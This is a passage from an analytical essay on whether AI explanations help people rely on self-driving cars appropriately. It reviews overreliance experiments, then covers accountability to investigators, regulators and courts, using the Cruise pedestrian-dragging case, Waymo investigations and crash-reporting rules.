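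The two scores add up to 92% without explanations, 79% with the dashboard and 59% with the language model. Tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each answer would average 100%. People with the language model, who could type any question, gave up on average 48% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and 89% of their right answers when it was wrong.

I wouldn't rely heavily on those totals, because each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice, and averaging over people who disagreed with the AI different numbers of times can distort the scores. For example, people in the group without explanations switched in 31% of all disagreements, which is lower than the average for either kind of disagreement. He and colleagues also added the language model after preregistering the study. Still, the language model group resisted wrong advice significantly less often than the dashboard group,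 so being able to ask anything didn't protect people.

Chatting with the language model didn't help participants understand the AI either. He and colleagues compared the three details that participants considered most important with those that had most influenced the AI. The language model group was significantly worse at identifying these than the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues claim in their abstract that the chats improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in either. If anything, the language model group reported slightly less trust than the others with explanations, yet it followed wrong advice most often, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

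He and colleagues blame an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. People who had been working for an hour may also have been tired. Answers that misrepresented the AI can't be the whole explanation, because the what-if tool ran the AI on the changed application and reported the result.

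The study only approximates a passenger asking a car why it braked. Participants had to look at two kinds of explanation for each loan application, even when nothing puzzled them, and they never learned what happened to the loan. A startled passenger has a specific question and has just seen what the car did. No comparable experiment has yet given passengers a faithful answer to such a question and measured whether they became better at judging when to trust the car.

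### When checking is cheap

Learning that an applicant's income drove the AI's advice doesn't make it much easier to check whether the advice is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations so often fail. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation is about as much work as doing the task alone, many people won't bother and will just accept the advice. A simplified version of the idea is that someone checks when

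$$q\times L>c$$

where *q* is the chance she thinks there is that the AI is wrong, *L* is what a mistake would cost her and *c* is the effort of checking. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it lowers *c* enough.

They tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the route instead of solving the maze.

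In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the large ones, where finding a route alone was hardest. Based on their theory, Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help with the medium mazes too. Further studies supported the theory in other ways. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, such as a highlighted line rather than a list of directions like "left, up, right". People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

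This is good evidence that explanations don't always make people gullible. But the researchers drew every wrong route to visibly break the rules, whereas a real system's mistake may come with an explanation that looks fine. Bansal's highlighted words could make a wrong answer look well supported. People could see the \$350,000 figure for each bathroom, but it helped them only if they first noticed that the apartment was odd.

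Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, though they didn't eliminate it.

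People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Similarly, drivers in the study by Koo and colleagues felt worse about the message that made them drive most safely. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, making people pause also led them to reject more correct advice, so some of the apparent improvement came from replacing overreliance with underreliance.

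Buçinca and colleagues included a button for requesting advice because they expected people to think harder about advice they had asked for. A car that explains itself only when asked would work similarly. In He's study, participants also asked for explanations but still accepted most of the wrong advice, so asking may not be enough.

### Drivers have seconds

In He's study, the language model group spent about 40 minutes longer than the group without explanations, or four more minutes per loan. A car travelling at 43 miles per hour, as Uber's was in Tempe, covers nearly three miles in four minutes. Just before a crash, the driver of a partly automated car has no time to ask a question, but she may have time to check one short message against the road. She can check "Braking for pedestrian" quickly by looking for the pedestrian, while "Close to cyclist: 31%" takes longer because she has to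 work out what the number means.

A more basic problem is that the most dangerous mistake may be failing to act. In the experiments, people accepted or rejected an answer the AI gave. But Uber's car carried on as if the road were clear, so there was no braking to explain and nothing to prompt a question. CW-Net's dashboard did better in the cyclist test because it continuously showed a probability, so the safety driver could notice that the probability stayed low when it should have risen.

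A display of the car's uncertainty works in a similar way. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator of a car driving itself through snow. Only one of two groups could see a continuous display of how well the car could cope with the conditions. Drivers with the display trusted the car less. They also took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

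The drivers seem to have relaxed when the car was handling the situation and reacted when it wasn't, which is what Lee and See mean by temporal specificity. Like the percentages in Bansal's experiment, the display showed people when to be careful without giving reasons, and that may be more useful to a driver than knowing why the car is doing something.

Faster takeovers address only one of the two errors, since a driver could also take over when there was no need. A display like this also helps only if the car's confidence scores are accurate. Neural networks' scores often don't match how often they are right, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct their network's scores before using them. A car that showed high confidence while making a mistake would encourage its driver to look away when they needed to take over.

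The AIs that Bansal, He and Vasconcelos used were also wrong far more often than those on the road, between 16% and 35% of the time. A driver whose car goes weeks without a mistake may estimate *q* as close to zero and stop checking, even though *L* could be her life.

The driver can still ask questions once she has parked. Learning that the car struggles with cyclists could prepare her for the next cyclist. The apartment experiments suggest that this knowledge won't help unless she notices the cyclist, so the car might still need to warn her at the time.

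### Ehsan's pacifier screen

Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), the car had a "pacifier" screen for anxious passengers that showed hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. Ehsan thought the screen was meant to reassure passengers by letting them see why the car acted as it did, but he found it more strange than soothing.

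Even if a screen soothed passengers, it might soothe them just as well when the car was about to make a mistake. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Mark Riedl argued that explanations can lead people to trust an AI too much even if its designers don't mean to mislead anyone. They had found that people with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in an AI whose explanations were just numbers.

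Ehsan wants AIs to explain their decisions in language a person would use, and in a way that makes people think about the decisions instead of just agreeing with them. He and Riedl recorded people talking through their moves in the video game Frogger, then trained a network to translate a game-playing AI's moves into similar remarks, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck."

But this remark is what a person might have said about the move, and the AI may have moved left for some other reason. A fluent explanation seems at least as likely as a column of numbers to make people trust the AI too much. Riedl defends such commentary by saying it can help people follow what is happening even if it doesn't describe how the machine works. He felt that the human commentators on a match played by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, helped in this way. That is reasonable for spectators of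 a board game, but someone deciding whether a car is safe to ride in needs to know the real reason for what it does.

Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people often treat explanations as a general sign of competence, without judging each one on its content. Robotaxi passengers are especially exposed to this problem because they can't take the wheel, so an explanation mostly changes their general impression of the car and whether they ride again. If they do treat explanations as a sign of competence, a robotaxi with a poor safety record could gain as much from explaining itself as one with a good record.

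One reply is that many people trust robotaxis too little. If a service is safer than the alternatives, an explanation that persuades a nervous person to ride leaves her better off, even if it persuades her for a bad reason. That justifies the outcome in a city where the service has a long, good record, but she would need that record, rather than the explanation, to tell the service from a worse one. A what-if question about her own trip, such as how the car would handle tonight's snow, could help more if the answer matched what the car would actually do.

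Engineers have the best chance of using explanations well. They have hours rather than seconds to check them, a mistake could have serious consequences, and finding a fault inside a neural network is hard without help. If explanations reduce overreliance by making an AI's output easier to verify, they should reduce it most among engineers.

Time and training aren't enough, though. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and others gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft two popular tools that explain models with charts. The tools sometimes helped them spot missing data, but the professionals often misread the charts and became too willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Kaur was particularly surprised that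 people made up stories to account for oddities in the data.

An engineer can avoid this by treating the explanation as a guess and testing it, as Kenny and colleagues did when they removed the traffic cone. Their test ruled out the safety driver's account, which studying the dashboard for longer could not have done.

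## Questions asked by investigators, regulators and courts

Robotaxi passengers may not need to question the car themselves to trust it. Few will be able to, for example by rerunning a drive without a traffic cone to see whether the car still stops. Airline passengers can't question the autopilot either, but they have good reason to board, partly because someone competent can find out what it did if the flight goes wrong. If cars can work the same way, investigators, regulators and courts could question them, and everyone else could base their trust on the answers.

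### Trusting the people who ask

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave one of the best-known arguments for relying on informed judges in her BBC Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she observes that hospitals, schools and companies were publishing more about themselves than ever while people reported trusting them less. She thinks this happened because deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. Publishing more does little to reduce deception and may encourage it, since people who know everyone will read their reports have a reason to make them bland or evasive.

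She argues that to place trust well, people must be able to trace a claim to its source, ask questions and see whether the answers hold up. Socrates refused to write his ideas down partly because readers can't question a text, and they can't question a safety report on a carmaker's website either.

Most people lack the time or knowledge to check everything they rely on. O'Neill therefore wants institutions to account for themselves to independent people with enough experience to assess the evidence. She admits that this doesn't remove the need for trust. Someone who relies on a surgeon's explanation already trusts the surgeon, and she sees no complete answer to the question of who should check the people doing the checking.

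Her evidence that openness has failed is rather weak. It consists mostly of polls, and elsewhere in the lectures she argues that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they trust. But the argument about checking doesn't depend on the polls.

Some philosophers apply a similar idea to AI, holding that trust in a system properly belongs to the whole arrangement of people and institutions around it. A patient doesn't have to understand the network that reads her scan if she can trust her doctor, who relies on technicians who know how the network performs. A robotaxi passenger would likewise trust a chain of engineers, regulators and investigators.

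One objection is that the passenger then trusts the experts, not the car, and could take their advice to ride while remaining sceptical of the machine. This matters little if she only wants to decide whether to get in, because her reliance will be appropriate as long as the experts are right. A more serious problem is that the chain of trust can break. If nobody can find out why the network braked, adding more people to the chain won't help. If the company knows but won't say, everyone further along is relying on a false account.

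### What the airliner comparison supports

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores at least 88 kinds of measurement on newer American aircraft, and a second recorder for cockpit sound. After a crash in the United States, the NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, recovers both recorders. The airline and the manufacturer contribute technical staff to the inquiry but don't control its conclusions. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

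Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Communications of the ACM that AI systems need a detailed audit trail like a flight recorder's. An agency could use it to analyse a failure, assign penalties and require changes. In aviation, accident investigators mostly leave penalties to other bodies, so that people can speak to them without the inquiry becoming a trial.

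The Boeing 737 MAX shows the strength and limits of this system. After a Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018, the data recorder showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Investigators had a good idea of the cause within weeks, but other 737 MAXs kept flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Passengers had trusted the Federal Aviation Administration, but in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about that software.

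Self-driving cars that rely on neural networks are harder to investigate than the 737 MAX. People wrote the rules that the plane's software followed, so engineers could compare the recorded sensor readings with those rules and work out why the nose went down. A neural network has no such rules, so investigators need the recording and also a way to rerun the moment with something changed.

Robotaxis also crash far more often than airliners. Airliner crashes are rare enough for each to get a full inquiry, but investigators have to choose which robotaxi crashes to examine, and they often base that choice on the company's description of each crash.

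### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. The light turned green, and a woman walked into the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan struck her, threw her in front of the robotaxi and drove off. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

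Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out why. The firm's staff spent several days going through the car's data frame by frame to see what the software had perceived, predicted and planned. In a summary on its website, Cruise reports that the car had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But it classified its collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

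The software would have let the car travel up to 100 feet, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the later investigation. The car stopped sooner because its wheels were turning at different speeds, with one spinning on the woman's leg, and the software treated the difference as a sign of a broken sensor. Cruise engineers presented these findings to colleagues around noon the next day, less than 15 hours after the crash.

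So the car's data could answer the most important questions almost immediately. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company did with the answers, reading more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California regulators. Luu's notes give the main events of 3 October:

- 12:53 a.m.: Cruise issues a press statement saying that the Nissan caused the crash. It doesn't mention the dragging, which staff say they didn't yet know about.
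- 3:45 a.m.: An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved another one or two car lengths after the collision.
- 6:45 a.m.: Senior leaders discuss correcting the statement or releasing the full video, and do neither.
- 10:30 and 11:30 a.m.: Cruise shows the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and then to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The connection falters both times, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging.
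- 1:40 p.m.: Cruise sends NHTSA the full video.
- 2:37 p.m.: Cruise files its written report with NHTSA, leaving out the dragging.
- 3:30 p.m.: City transport, police and fire officials watch the video without technical trouble. They see the dragging and ask about it.

The right to question a company or a car is of little use to someone who doesn't know that information is missing. Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and answer any questions. In the morning, a regulator who had watched the picture freeze had no reason to ask whether the car had started moving again. The plan worked in the afternoon, when the officials had seen enough to know what to ask.

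NHTSA's form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so disclosure didn't depend on anyone thinking of the right question. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, records that the company left the dragging out of this report and out of a second one, filed on 11 October. According to Luu, nobody had told the paralegal who filed the second report to add the dragging. Cruise first described it to NHTSA in writing on 3 November. By then, the Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

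It is harder to establish whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that it did, and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that the robotaxi had caused the crash. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

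The two findings could both be true, since Cruise says the law firm's conclusion was about the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned a written report. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and the firm interviewed no regulators. Its report is candid and often damning, but an independent inquiry would have been more convincing on the question that mattered most to its clients. State regulators rejected calls for one, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

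The penalties came from four authorities.

| Authority | What it imposed |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | \$112,500 fine |
| NHTSA | \$1.5 million penalty, and two years of regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and safety measures |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | \$500,000 criminal fine, and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms |

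The California Public Utilities Commission began its case with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to show why it shouldn't be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. A judge found that Cruise went 15 days without giving the commission a full account, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. At \$7,500 a day, the resulting fine was the largest the commission could impose, Claims Journal (2024) reported.

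The fines total about \$2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the \$8 million settlement Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company stopped driving nationwide, its chief executive left, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. A company deciding whether to volunteer bad news has more to fear from losing permission to operate than from fines of this size.

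The car's data showed the dragging and much of its cause, and more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed regulators, so the car itself wasn't the obstacle in this case. But the decisive mistake was in the software that detects and responds to collisions, which compares sensor signals with a threshold and then selects a manoeuvre. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether investigators could have explained a mistake inside a neural network.

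### Robotaxi investigations since Cruise

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a video showed one of the cars driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Cameras on school buses in Austin also recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally. Waymo recalled its software that December, but Austin's school district reported more violations after the company had updated its cars. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

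Much of the evidence came from cameras that Waymo didn't control, so the company couldn't have hidden the incidents. This footage was especially useful because federal rules require reports only of crashes. But a bus camera can't show why the car failed to wait. The car may not have detected the flashing lights, or it may have detected them and planned badly, and only Waymo has the data to tell which. NHTSA can inspect, investigate and require answers to specific questions, according to its order against Cruise. It sent Waymo a list of such questions.

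NHTSA also opened an investigation of the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo struck a child. Waymo reported that its car had slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. The agency said it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

Waymo's figures may well be right, and an investigator with the car's data could check the speeds. But the figures only compare how well the car and a human driver would have braked once the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, in which case a driver at 17 miles per hour would be the wrong comparison. An outside investigator is valuable here because she can ask questions that the company didn't.

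### What officials can now demand

In the United States, a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires companies to report specified crashes involving automated cars or cars with driver assistance. Companies face a civil penalty for each day they fail to report. When Cruise filed its reports, the deadline for a first report was one day. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 allows five days for serious crashes and lets companies report many minor ones monthly.

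The longer deadline has some merit, because a company with five days has less excuse for leaving something out than Cruise did when it filed its first report within a day of a chaotic night. But regulators may learn of a dangerous fault four days later, while the rest of the fleet is still on the road. The order requires a narrative of the crash, but not the car's data or an explanation of its decision. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

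UN Regulation 157, which applies in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stands ready to take over. It requires a device that records the time of events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take control, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision.

This record can show whether the car or the driver was in control, which is often the first thing an insurer wants to know. The rule doesn't require the record to include camera images or the alternatives the planner considered, so it can't establish why the car braked. The UN has also drafted a broader regulation meant to cover driverless cars.

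Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with what Cruise did. Under the Act, the company behind a self-driving car commits a crime if it gives officials false or misleading safety information, or withholds information that they require. A more serious offence applies when the deception is connected with a death or serious injury, and senior managers can be liable too. Because the duty falls on the company, it would be hard to excuse a report like Cruise's second one because the paralegal who filed it didn't know the facts.

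The Act also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to test the offences.

None of these rules requires that people be able to question a car. They give officials the power to question companies and, in some cases, a basic record to check the answers against. The transparency standard that Winfield helped write describes what accident investigators should be able to learn from a machine, but a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

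### Secrets, selection and publicity

Companies object that detailed answers would reveal trade secrets. The objection has some basis, because a competitor could learn a lot from a description of how Cruise's software chose between manoeuvres. But to protect such secrets, much of the description of how the car detects a collision and judges where it was hit is blacked out in the public version of Exponent's report. Because the car misjudged where it was hit, outside engineers can't check the reasoning behind Exponent's published conclusion.

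A regulator or court can usually deal with trade secrets by reading the details in confidence. NHTSA could study the unredacted report, and a judge can let the other side's expert see a company's software if she agrees not to share it. The public then has to trust the people who saw the secrets, as O'Neill's approach would lead us to expect. Facts about a crash, such as whether a car dragged someone 20 feet, aren't trade secrets.

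Selective disclosure is a more serious problem, because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. Cruise's press statement was accurate in saying that the Nissan caused the first collision. Forms with compulsory questions help, but Cruise left out the answer on one. Independent records help more. After the Cruise crash, these could have included footage from a passer-by's phone or cameras on nearby buildings, and the marks on the road, which a Cruise contractor photographed that night.

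Gilpin argued in her 2018 talk that crash data should be available to outsiders. At the time, researchers trying to explain the Uber crash had little more than a video. The NTSB later obtained the car's data and eventually corrected its preliminary account. Wider access would let more people find such errors, but street recordings also show the faces and movements of people who never agreed to appear in a public file. Giving qualified researchers supervised access would be a reasonable compromise.

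Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency shouldn't be treated as accountability. People who can see inside a system, they say, don't necessarily understand it or have the power to change it, and an organisation can hide something important by releasing it among masses of trivial material. *Towards a Sociology of Institutional Transparency* (2017) similarly describes a one-way openness in government that obscures more than it reveals. A robotaxi company could publish crash statistics, animations and positive accounts of its safety culture without letting anyone ask a follow-up question.

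These criticisms apply more to publishing information than to questioning. An investigator who can demand a particular file, and suspend a permit if it doesn't arrive, has both things that Ananny and Crawford find missing. Even the best published statistics can't replace that power. Waymo's do let outsiders check some of its claims, and IIHS has done so.

The philosopher Nguyen approaches O'Neill's worry differently in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can follow. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent simpler reasons or do only what they can easily justify. A carmaker that has to satisfy every passenger faces the same temptation, because a simple story about a pedestrian will please more people than an account of a misjudged impact. This is some reason to have experts do the most demanding questioning,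 provided they don't come to see everything as the company does.

### Explanations under cross-examination

Courts have sometimes believed machines too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to the records that might have shown a fault. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained errors that could create false shortfalls in branch accounts.

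Sussman wanted to take the car's AI to court, but in practice a lawyer would cross-examine an expert who had studied the car. In American federal courts, the side calling an expert must show that her opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Judges often consider whether the method can be tested and how often it is wrong. A rule proposed in August 2025 would apply the same standard to machine output offered without an expert.

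Suppose an expert testifies that a car braked because it detected a pedestrian. A competent opponent would probably press her on these points:

1. The record has to be complete, and someone must be able to show that nobody has altered it since the crash.
2. The expert must have tested the software version that was driving, not a later release or a simplified copy.
3. When she reruns the recorded moment unchanged, the car must brake as it did on the road. If the software involves chance, she needs many runs and has to report all of them.
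4. When she removes the pedestrian and leaves everything else alone, the braking should stop or become much rarer.
5. She has to know how often her method names the wrong cause, preferably from tests on faults that someone else planted.
6. The other side's expert must be able to repeat the tests and choose new ones.

A language model's statement that it braked for a pedestrian does not meet most of these requirements on its own. CW-Net's concepts would do better because they are part of the planner's decision. But an opponent would bring up their many false alarms, and the expert would need to test directly whether the concept had caused the braking. Gilpin's argument tree would be easy to cross-examine line by line, but it has never controlled a car.

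The Cruise crash shows why the opponent should be able to choose tests. Cruise calls the misjudged impact the cause of the pullover and the map error a contributing factor. An engineer could check this by rerunning the software twice, once with only the classification of the impact corrected and once with only the map corrected. If correcting the map alone would have kept the car still, the map error deserves more prominence than Cruise gives it. Exponent declined to name a single root cause because too many things had interacted.

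Even a perfect answer about the cause wouldn't settle who was at fault. The data can show that the car didn't detect the woman underneath it. Whether Cruise should have fitted a sensor there, or made the car wait for a person to check before it moved, depends on what a careful company would have done. To decide that, a court would need evidence about costs, known risks and other companies' designs, much of which is in emails and test reports rather than in the car.

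An injured person is also unlikely to have the money for an engineering team like Exponent's, and companies often settle before anyone tests their explanation in public. A court could reduce this disadvantage by ordering the company to preserve the car's data and software, run the tests the injured person's expert requests and hand over every result, including those that don't help its case.
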